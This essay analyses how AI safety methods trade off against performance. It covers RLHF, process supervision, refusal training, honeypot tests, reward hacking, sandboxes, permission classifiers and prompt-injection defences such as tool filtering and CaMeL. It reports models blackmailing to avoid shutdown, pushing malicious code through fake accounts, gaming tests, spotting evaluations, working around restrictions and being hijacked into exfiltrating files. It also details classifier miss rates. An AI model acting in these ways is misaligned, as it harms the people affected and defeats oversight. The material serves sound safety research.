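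Even experts with detailed records can disagree about what caused an improvement. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how, in the summer of 2026, the institute discovered that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people outside the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Both organizations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. But they disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training could explain the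 improvement, or the newer models could have realized that they were being evaluated.

Safety training may itself make a model better at spotting tests, so holding the base model fixed doesn't solve this problem. A developer can run the same test with and without obvious signs that it is a test, and report both results. If a method lowers the rate of bad behaviour only when those signs are present, it has probably taught the model to recognize tests.

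The developer can also compare test results with behaviour in real use. Hsu and Arnesen did this, and they say OpenAI is starting to do it regularly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and with auditors who look for failures. Monitoring works best for behaviour that is common enough to count. Developers can't wait for many real supply-chain attacks to happen before checking whether a test predicted them, so for the rarest and most serious harms they still depend on tests that the model may recognize as tests.

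## Language-model training methods credited with both benefits

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that modest interventions to make a model helpful, honest and harmless did not compromise the performance of large models. Later papers claimed that safety training can even improve performance. The evidence for one of the two benefits, safety and performance, is often much better than for the other.

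### Human feedback: a tax on small models, a bonus for large ones

Anthropic's Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained chat assistants on people's choices between pairs of replies. Some crowdworkers asked a model for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful and honest reply at each turn. Others tried to provoke harmful replies, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a separate preference model, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

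Bai and colleagues asked whether this training compromises a model's abilities and, for large models, answered with "an almost-categorical no". They used seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and language to compare each trained model with the raw model it started from. The small models lost a lot of accuracy, which the paper calls a severe alignment tax. At 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, the trained models beat the raw ones when the prompt contained only the question, and matched them when it also contained a few solved examples.

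The second result helps to explain the first. If the training had given the large models new knowledge, they should have kept their advantage over the raw models when both were given examples. More likely, it taught them to recognize what kind of answer a question needs, which a few examples can also teach. The programming results suggest the same. Bai and colleagues took models that had already trained on Python code and gave them the ordinary human-feedback training, which contained almost no code. The large ones improved modestly on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but a raw model did slightly better when its prompt included a couple of code examples. The training therefore helped users who typed in a bare question, but an engineer could have got the same improvement by adding examples to the prompt, without any safety training.

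The set-up may also explain part of the contrast between small and large models. The multiple-choice questions listed the possible answers in the prompt, a format that tends to help large models and hurt small ones. The feedback also came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited models of that size best.

To see what made the assistants safer, Bai and colleagues also trained models on the helpfulness choices alone. These models were far easier to provoke into harmful replies than the models trained on both kinds of choice. The comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the harmlessness data, so it is good evidence that those data reduced harm, at least under the kinds of attack the crowdworkers tried.

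The bonus and the safety gain may also have come from different data. The helpfulness choices teach a model to follow instructions, which probably helps it answer benchmark questions, whereas learning to turn down a bank robber probably doesn't. To find the tax or bonus from the harmlessness data alone, a developer should compare the benchmark scores of the model trained on both kinds of choice with those of the helpfulness-only model. A comparison with the raw model would combine the effects of both kinds.

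There is some reason to expect safety training to reduce helpfulness. A preference model trained only on helpfulness choices did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness choices, and one trained only on harmlessness choices did much worse than chance at predicting helpfulness choices. This makes sense, since a model that always rewards helpfulness will prefer the reply that helps the robber. The conflict had less effect on larger preference models. When the researchers increased the weight on harmlessness tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness choices fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones. If so, where safety training seems to reduce helpfulness less than it once did, part of the difference is due to more capable models.

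The other safety measures moved less clearly. Scores on TruthfulQA rose in the large models, but that benchmark has a high capabilities correlation. The trained models wrote more positively about every racial and religious group tested, yet their gender biases closely resembled those of the raw models. "Safer" in this paper therefore mainly means harder to provoke. (Whether research that made chatbots so much more useful was good for the world is a separate dispute.)

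### Process supervision and the mathematics scores

A year later, OpenAI researchers claimed a negative alignment tax in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The paper compared two ways of training a reward model, here a model that scores solutions to mathematics problems. With outcome supervision, the reward model learns only from whether each solution reached the right answer. With process supervision, it learns from human labels on each step up to the first mistake.

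The process-supervised model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. A five-step solution with 0.95 for every step scores 0.77. If one step gets 0.2 instead, the score drops to 0.16. An outcome-supervised model has to infer which step made a solution wrong. On hard problems, nearly every solution contains an error, so labeling another one as wrong gives the model little information.

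To compare the reward models, the researchers had a fixed model, built from GPT-4, write many solutions to each problem. They took the solution each reward model scored highest and used a program to check its final answer. The process-supervised model's top-scored solutions were correct for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. The process-supervised model beat the outcome-supervised model at every number of solutions tested, and its lead widened as the number grew.

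These two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the comparison was not quite fair. The process-supervised model was trained on about a tenth as much data, but the researchers had picked most of it to be instructive, favouring wrong solutions that looked convincing. So they ran a smaller experiment in which the reward models learned from identical solutions and only the labels differed. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the large process-supervised model to label the solutions. Process supervision gave better results with every amount of data.

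They also tested the large reward models on questions from recent exams, which could not have been in the underlying model's pretraining data. The table includes majority voting, which takes the most common answer and needs no reward model.

| Exam | Questions | Outcome supervision | Process supervision | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
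| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

Process supervision leads outcome supervision by 9.1 percentage points overall. If the two results had come from separate sets of 234 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.3 points, and the lead would be just over two standard errors. But both reward models scored solutions to the same questions, which usually makes the uncertainty smaller. Together with the results on MATH, this is good evidence that process supervision improved performance. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, qualifies the claim of a negative tax with "at least in the math domain".

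A negative alignment tax also requires that the method make the system safer. Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision does this, but they don't measure it. They reason that process supervision directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, while outcome supervision rewards anything that produces the right result, which a model could in the worst case learn to exploit. A LessWrong post, also titled *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, objects that the experiments are about capabilities and connect to safety only by analogy.

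The objection is right about these experiments. The program checked only final answers, so a solution that reached the right answer by bad reasoning counted as a success. The model that wrote the solutions also never trained on either reward model's scores, so it couldn't learn to exploit them, which is the danger process supervision is supposed to reduce.

The two goals can diverge in how solutions are scored. The people who labelled steps could call a step neutral if, for example, it was subtly misleading but technically valid. The researchers could have the reward model treat neutral steps as good or bad when it scored a solution, and treating them as good gave the best results in mathematics. Somebody who wanted reasoning that people can trust might well have preferred to count misleading steps as bad and accept worse results in mathematics.

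Better evidence for safety comes from an earlier study by Uesato and colleagues (2022), as Lightman and colleagues describe it. In that study, on grade-school mathematics, process and outcome supervision led to similar rates of wrong final answers, but process supervision reduced the use of incorrect reasoning to reach correct answers. Because performance was about equal, better performance can't explain the better reasoning. The less impressive result for mathematics is therefore the more informative one for safety. (Lightman and colleagues think their own method pulled ahead because they used much more process supervision.)

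To test the full claim, a developer could train two copies of a model by reinforcement learning, one with process supervision and one with outcome supervision, and save versions of both that give the same number of correct answers. People would then check how many of those answers rely on an invalid step. The developer should also include tasks where a model can earn the reward by taking a shortcut instead of doing the work, because outcome supervision is likely to do the most damage there.

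Even a good result would not show that valid mathematics leads to safe behaviour, because writing a proof does not involve deciding whether to admit a mistake or deceive a user. The steps a model writes down may also differ from the computation that produced its answer, in which case the labellers have approved an explanation rather than the reasoning itself.

### Refusing less and harming less

OpenAI's more recent methods aim at a different kind of performance, which is answering harmless requests instead of refusing them. A model that refuses a harmless medical question has failed its user, even if it could have answered correctly. If safety training reduces such refusals, people will find the model more helpful, although it has gained no new knowledge or skill.

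Deliberative alignment, which Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in December 2024, is a training method for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The developer provides its own safety rules and has a model reason about them while answering sample requests. The developer then trains the model on that reasoning and those answers with the rules removed from the prompt, so the model has to recall them. Next, the developer uses reinforcement learning, in which another model that can read the rules scores the answers. Guan and colleagues reported that the method made models harder to jailbreak and also less likely to refuse harmless requests.

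To check a claim like this, a reader needs to know how often the model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. The old model answers 100 of the harmful requests and refuses 200 of the harmless ones. One new model answers 50 of the harmful requests but refuses 300 of the harmless ones, so it has probably just become more cautious. Another answers 50 and refuses 100, so it makes fewer errors of both kinds.

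A refusal rate alone would not distinguish these models, and a combined score can hide what changed. Over all 2,000 requests, the old model decides correctly 85% of the time, the cautious one 82.5% and the better one 92.5%. The cautious model scores lower than the old one, though it gives half as many harmful answers. These scores also depend on the equal mix of harmful and harmless requests. Harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones in ordinary use, so a score weighted by real traffic would mostly measure wrongful refusals.

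Even an improvement in both rates can come from greater capability, because a model that understands requests better will make fewer mistakes of both kinds. The comparison should therefore include an equally capable model with ordinary refusal training.

A model trained with deliberative alignment both learns the safety rules and thinks before it answers. If a developer compares it with an older model that answers at once, either change could account for the improvement. Developers can separate the two effects by testing models with and without the safety training, each with and without time to think.

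Suppose a model without extra thinking or safety training gives harmful answers to 30% of harmful requests. Thinking alone reduces this to 20%, safety training alone to 12%, and both together to 4%. The training then removes 16 to 18 percentage points and the thinking 8 to 10, so the training accounts for most of the reduction. If thinking alone instead reduced the rate to 8% and training alone to 25%, with both together still at 4%, the thinking would account for most of it, and a company that later shortened the thinking to save money would lose most of the safety gain. The same test has to cover wrongful refusals, because extra thinking could reduce harmful answers but increase wrongful refusals, or the reverse.

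Another control takes little extra work. The training examples come from a model that has the rules in its prompt, so the developer can test that model too. If it behaves as well as the trained model, the training has removed the need for a long prompt but has not made the model any safer than the prompt did.

The training may also leave earlier tendencies in place. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in such models to the base model and proposes a correction applied while the model is answering. If so, the model would be like a warehouse robot whose policy, without the safety constraint, still heads for people.

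### Safe answers in place of refusals

OpenAI's safe-completion training changes what the model learns to judge. Traditional refusal training teaches the model to decide whether a request looks harmful and then either answer or refuse. This works badly for dual-use requests, which can serve harmless or harmful purposes. For example, a question about how to open a lock without its key may come from a burglar or from someone locked out of their own house. The model can't distinguish the two, and either full instructions or a flat refusal would be wrong for one of them.

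*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that depends on the model's answer. It penalizes unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewards helpfulness, including indirect help such as a safer alternative. A model trained this way might explain in general terms why cheap locks are easy to open and suggest calling a locksmith. The paper reports better safety on dual-use requests, less severe failures and substantially more helpfulness, in controlled experiments and in a comparison of the released models GPT-5 and o3.

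The controlled experiments are the better evidence for the method, because GPT-5 differed from o3 in much more than safety training.

Measuring the harm is harder than it was for refusals, because a partial answer is neither a refusal nor full compliance. Graders need to score each answer separately for helpfulness and potential harm, preferably without knowing which model wrote it. They also need to report more than the average severity of the failures. Suppose the old model gives 10 harmful answers per 1,000 requests, with an average severity of 8 on a ten-point scale, and the new one gives 30, with an average of 3. The average failure is milder, but total severity has risen from 80 to 90. OpenAI's paper reports an improvement in safety as well as in severity, so total severity did not necessarily rise there, but a developer could hide such an increase by publishing only the average.

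A patient user can also ask several questions and combine the partial answers. Graders who look at one reply at a time would miss this, so a good comparison should include long conversations in which someone tries to assemble the complete instructions.

### Improving the test score or the behaviour

A model's safety score can improve a great deal without much change in how the model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic ran into this problem after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes took extreme actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to fix this behavior. The main tests were honeypots, situations that tempt the model to misbehave, in this case by resorting to blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

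The obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas, so the researchers generated thousands of them and kept only the examples in which the assistant resisted the temptation. They then tried examples in which it also explained its ethical reasons, and finally conversations in which the user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour on the three honeypots.

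| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar dilemmas | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

On the honeypots alone, the last two methods look equally good, except that one needs more data. They differed in a separate automated audit, which covered a much broader range of bad behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, whereas the model trained on advice did best overall, even though its training data looked much less like the honeypots.

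Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like cases risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They also saw this in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on the dilemmas.

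Some of their controls help show why the advice data worked. In the last stage of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave and why. Without that stage, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. The quality of the answers therefore mattered a great deal, and training on conversations about ethical dilemmas was not enough by itself. The researchers also repeated some of the dilemma comparisons with 8,000 conversations in each data set and got similar results, so the number of examples probably does not explain the differences.

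The models in these experiments had finished pretraining before Anthropic published its account of the original honeypots, so their pretraining data could not have included it. They could still have recognized the dilemmas as tests, and training on thousands of similar ones may have made them better at recognizing tests, though Kutasov and colleagues don't establish this. Their own explanation is that safety training for Claude 4 consisted mostly of ordinary chat, and good behaviour there did not carry over to tasks in which the model used tools on its own. Consistent with this, adding tool descriptions to the training conversations made the honeypot results improve faster, even though the model never needed the tools.

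A related experiment shows why it is hard to tell what a model has learned from its trained behaviour alone. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values, depending on the documents. Two models may therefore give the same answers on everything the alignment training covered and still act differently in a new situation.

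Evaluations of a dual-benefit method should include some safety tests that resemble nothing in the training data. If a developer reports that a method raised both a coding score and a safety score, they should also say how closely the training cases resembled the safety test. If the resemblance was close, a separate audit is more useful evidence than the safety score.

### Claims about reward hacking

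Reward hacking means gaming the measure that training rewards, for example by writing a program that detects the tests it has to pass and produces the expected outputs without solving the problem. Methods that reduce it are natural candidates for claims of both benefits, because a model that stops cheating may do more real work. However, the usual performance score can fall even when the model does more real work.

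Suppose a model faces 100 programming tasks, and its score is the share of tasks on which its program passes the visible tests. It solves 60 tasks honestly and cheats on 20 of the other 40, so it scores 80%. After training against reward hacking, it solves 65 and cheats on 5 of the other 35, so it scores 70%. The developer would see an alignment tax of 10 points, though the model now solves 5 more tasks. Hidden tests that the model can't game would show the improvement.

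The example also shows how greater capability can be mistaken for greater honesty. A model has no need to cheat on a task it can solve, so a better programmer may cheat less often just because it gets stuck less often. The developer can allow for this by counting cheating only among the tasks that the model failed to solve honestly. Here that rate fell from 50% to about 14%, so the model did become less inclined to cheat when stuck. If its inclination had not changed, it would still have cheated on half of the 35 tasks, and the overall number would have fallen from 20 to about 17.

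Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less often than Opus 5.5 in peralice's traps, but the two models differ in many ways, so the lower rate can't be credited to any one training method. A test that compares training with and without such a method should include both tasks that can be gamed and tasks that can't.

Reducing one kind of misbehaviour also doesn't automatically reduce others. Kutasov and colleagues write that they neither claim nor believe that their methods would reduce the risk of reward hacking in a model whose training environments encourage it. They think developers also need to make the rewards consistent with the constitution. A near-zero blackmail rate therefore shouldn't count as evidence that a model won't cheat on its programming tests.

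### A safety measure that removes an ability

Some safety measures are meant to make a model worse at something. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which means that outsiders can download its parameters and run or modify it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training because it did not want an open release to let hackers do more with AI than they already can.

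*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model becoming better at finding and exploiting software flaws as its later training grew. Moonshot traced this to security material in a data set used midway through training and in the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed the material from both but kept the general coding tasks. It then tested versions trained with and without this material on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each version received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

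The version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version succeeded on 81.0%. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7%.

The apparent size of the effect depends on the comparison. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without it, the model would have gained 57.2 points over its predecessor, so the removal cut only about a sixth of that gain, or 9.5 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore much less dangerous than it would have been without the removal, but still much more dangerous than the model it replaced. Moonshot's Kimi blog attributes the new model's general progress to a large increase in training after K3, and that increase also improved its hacking.

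The comparison with DeepSeek partly supports Moonshot's reasoning. Kimi would have beaten DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash on this test if it had been trained with the security material, but it scored slightly lower without it, so an attacker who could already download V4.1-Flash gained little from Kimi's release. This argument depends on what others have already published, and it gets weaker if every company uses it to justify coming close to the current best.

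The 9.5-point drop is also the safety gain, so it differs from an ordinary alignment tax, which would be a loss in something Moonshot had wanted to preserve, such as general programming. The skill that helps an attacker exploit a flaw can also help a defender show that the flaw is serious and needs fixing, so whether the lower score is harmful or beneficial depends on who would have used the skill.

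The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. It also beat Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, by 61.2% to 55.95%. Removing the data clearly did not prevent the model from becoming strong at coding. But the extra training probably raised these scores, and it could have masked a loss from the missing data. To measure any such loss, Moonshot would need to run the two versions it used in the hacking test on the same general coding tests.

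An outside hacking test of both versions would also be useful. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined the previous model in July using ExploitBench. This test measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a complete working attack. Running this test on both versions of K3.1 Pro would show whether the removal has a similar effect on tasks that Moonshot did not choose. Testers could also retrain the released version on a modest amount of security material and measure how quickly the missing skill returns, since anyone who downloads the model can do the same.

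## Restrictions that let AI agents do more on their own

A developer can also leave a model's abilities unchanged and limit what it can access. This is common with agents, which are language models connected to tools that read files, run programs, send messages or move money. Performance improves because the operator no longer needs to approve every step. Similarly, if a fence keeps the warehouse robot away from people, it can work through the night without someone standing beside it, ready to stop it.

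The fence makes each trip safer but also increases the robot's exposure, so total harm could rise or fall.

### Sandboxes and permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on the user's computer. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file or running most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how constant approvals slow the work down and can lead to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve.

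Anthropic's remedy was a sandbox, a set of boundaries that the operating system enforces on the commands the agent runs. One boundary stops commands from modifying files outside the agent's working folder, and the other lets them connect only to approved servers. The sandbox needs both, because an agent with open network access could send out the user's private keys, and an agent with unrestricted file access could break out of the sandbox and regain the network. The agent works within these boundaries largely without asking for permission.

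Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. This figure measures interruptions avoided, not harmful actions blocked or harmless ones wrongly stopped. The safety claim rests instead on a good but limited argument about what a confined command can't do: an agent that can't reach a password can't leak it, whether the leak would have been caused by an attacker, a careless user or the model itself.

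A sandbox protects only what its boundary covers. According to Anthropic's documentation, the built-in sandbox covers shell commands, while the agent's file tools and its connections to outside services still run directly on the user's machine. A sandbox can also enforce its rules correctly and still let data out if the rules are incomplete. Claude Cowork, a related product for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that could contact Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to function. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could give the agent an attacker's key to those servers, and the agent then uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account.

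In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

### A classifier in place of the user

Many useful actions, such as publishing code or changing a shared database, affect things outside any sandbox. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an option between asking the user about every action and skipping all checks. A language model acting as a classifier approves or blocks actions.

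Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the mode approves actions. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no approval. For most other actions, a classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or anything the tools returned. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, and leaving out the tool outputs prevents an attacker from reaching it through text planted in a file or web page. The classifier's first stage quickly decides whether to allow or block an action, leaning towards blocking. A second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged. If it still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

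Anthropic tested the classifier on real actions by its employees' agents, on "overeager" actions that went beyond what a user had authorized, and on synthetic attempts to steal data.

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data thefts missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

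The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses, so it makes the system more convenient and less safe. The 17% figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

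Anthropic calls a 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for users who previously skipped all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully reviewed every action.

Few people seem to review permission prompts carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. That alone proves little, since most prompts are harmless, but an experiment also suggests that review is poor. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and swapped one permission prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so developers on real projects may be more careful, but they would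 have to be far more careful to match the classifier.

The evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic had a model re-grade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the article doesn't give the share of sessions flagged in each mode. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, the re-grading would have found such harm in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode ones, making auto mode slightly worse. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

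A third test included runs with the restriction switched off. The testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which hidden instructions were meant to hijack the agent. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But the success rate was only 0.09% with all permission checks bypassed, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of the auto mode result. Attacks succeeded more often against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and an equivalent review mode cut their success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. The effect of the review mode is much clearer there, even though more attacks still succeeded.

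### Giving an agent only the tools it needs

Hidden instructions of this kind are called prompt injections. An attacker puts them in an email, web page or document that the agent will read, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. One defence, tool filtering, is the closest counterpart of an action mask. Before the agent reads any outside text, a model selects the tools needed for the user's request, and the agent can use only those. An agent asked to summarize emails can then read them but not send any, so it cannot carry out a hidden instruction to forward the inbox.

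*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests such defences in a simulated office workspace, Slack chat, travel agency and bank. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 test cases that pair a task with an attack. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, tool filtering cut successful attacks from 57.7% to 6.8%, while ordinary task completion rose from 69.0% to 73.1%. The rise in completion may be due to chance, since each figure has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, but the fall in attacks is far too large to be explained that way.

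Two newer papers make the evidence less clear. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) re-scored the published GPT-4o logs for 76 of the tasks. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reran the filter on the banking tasks with Gemma 4, a much newer open-weight model with 26 billion parameters.

| | Successful attacks, no filter | Successful attacks, filter | Ordinary tasks completed, no filter | Ordinary tasks completed, filter |
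|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 results | 57.7% | 6.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o, re-scored in 2026 | 45.7% | 6.5% | 67.1% | 69.7% |
| Gemma 4, banking only, 2026 | 46.5% | 11.8% | 79.2% | 58.3% |

In the last row, the filter still prevents most attacks, but it lowers performance by about 21 points instead of improving it. Yu and colleagues explain that the filter also removed tools that the ordinary tasks needed. A small model may be worse at choosing which tools a task needs. The size of the loss is uncertain because there were only 16 ordinary banking tasks, each run three times.

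Banking is also a hard case for tool filtering. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) found that 15.3% of attacks got past a tool filter in banking tasks, but only 2.9% did in office tasks. Many office tasks only require reading, whereas an agent that has to pay a bill needs the payment tool, which is also the tool a thief wants it to use. Debenedetti and colleagues calculated that in 17% of their test cases, the tools the task required were enough to carry out the attack. *ToolFence* (2026) found that tool filtering was noticeably weaker when the attacker reused a permitted tool and changed only details such as the recipient. Filtering also fails when nobody can list the tools in advance, as when a user asks the agent to deal with whatever is in an email.

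How much a filter helps depends on the model it protects. When Shavit tried the same attack on GPT-5.2 with no defence, the model followed the hidden instructions in none of 20 runs, so a defence could not have improved the result. With only 20 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, and nearly half the banking attacks on Gemma 4 succeeded in the same year. A developer who quotes the 2024 reduction for a product built on a current model should first measure how often attacks on that model succeed without the filter.

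### Stronger guarantees and unfinished tasks

CaMeL, which AgentDojo's lead author and others introduced in 2025, addresses attacks that reuse a permitted tool. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), one model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A separate program then carries out the plan and calls the tools. A second model processes untrusted text but has no access to tools, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains. An instruction hidden in an email therefore can't add a step to the plan.

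A malicious email could still change a value that the plan uses, such as an account number. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call. For example, a policy might block a payment to an account number that appeared only in an email, even though the plan includes a payment.

These guarantees are much stronger than a filter's, and the attack results reflect this. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) lists no successful attacks on CaMeL in 963 attempts with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one with o4-mini. But CaMeL doesn't prevent every kind of manipulation. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that with isolated designs in general, a hotel could still plant text in its own listing to get itself recommended, because this requires no unauthorized tool call.

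The drop in completed tasks varies widely. Yu and colleagues cite a fall from 84% to 77% in CaMeL's headline configuration, and falls of 3 to 32 points across the six configurations in its main evaluation. Of the two 2025 models, o4-mini completed 74.3% of the travel tasks with CaMeL and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 1.4%. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL's released code on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system, which let a few attacks through.

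Some of this loss comes from the guarantee itself, because a plan written before the agent has read anything can't adapt to what it finds, but some of it is avoidable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that the plan must specify how to handle a tool's output before the tool runs, so CaMeL needs a description of each tool's output format. An ordinary agent doesn't need these descriptions because it can look at the output. The paper treats writing them as a modest, one-time job.

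A strict rule can also greatly reduce an agent's performance while preventing few attacks. *SPA* (2026) tested an agent that plans first, with and without rules on where untrusted data may go. Without the rules, four attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 53.0% of ordinary tasks. With them, no attack succeeded, and it completed 29.0%. Planning first had already stopped nearly all the attacks in this test, so adding the rules lowered task completion by 24 percentage points to stop the last four. That might be worthwhile for a bank but not for a travel agent.

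### Valid tool calls and safe ones

Developers also often constrain the format of an agent's output. A model writes a tool call token by token, and software can set to zero the probability of any token that would break the required format. If the payment tool expects a number for the amount, the model can't write a word instead. This is an action mask, and it makes agents more reliable because fewer calls fail.

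In safety terms, the constraint is a wall mask. It guarantees that the call names a real tool and fills in the right fields, but it would still allow a transfer of $10,000 to a thief's account. It can also increase harm. Suppose formatting errors used to make one call in five fail, equally often for good and bad calls. Once the constraint fixes these errors, the agent will carry out 25% more calls of both kinds.

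Yu and colleagues measured how often valid calls break policy, using an agent based on Gemma 4 in a simulated airline's customer service. The airline's written policy requires, for example, that the agent ask the customer to confirm before changing a booking. Of the 353 calls that changed something, 234 (66.3%) broke the policy. Many of these lacked a required confirmation, and the share of calls that broke the policy drops to 36.8% if one "yes" from the customer may cover several changes.

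They then added a gate that checks each call against rules compiled from the policy, and violations fell to 3 of 116 calls. The total number of calls fell by two thirds, but almost all of that drop was in calls that broke the policy. The number that followed it hardly changed, from 119 to 113. The agent also completed 47.6% of its tasks, up from 39.2%. That rise could be chance, though the share of tasks it completed on every attempt rose significantly, whether it had two, three or four attempts. Here the gate is a plausible dual-benefit method. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, a similar gate stopped every attack but cut completion of ordinary tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%, because those tasks often involve people and links that the user never named and the agent has to look up.

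### When safer actions add up to more harm

The evidence so far mostly concerns harm per action, per attack or per session. Suppose a company's agent takes 20,000 unsupervised actions a month and one in 10,000 causes harm, so the company should expect two harmful actions a month. It installs a sandbox that reduces the rate to one in 40,000. Because the agent is now safer, the company lets it work nights and weekends, and it takes 120,000 unsupervised actions a month. The company should now expect three harmful actions a month instead of two, even though each action is a quarter as likely to cause harm.

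The break-even rule follows from dividing the new figures by the old ones. Expected harm falls only if

(new harm rate ÷ old harm rate) × (new exposure ÷ old exposure) < 1

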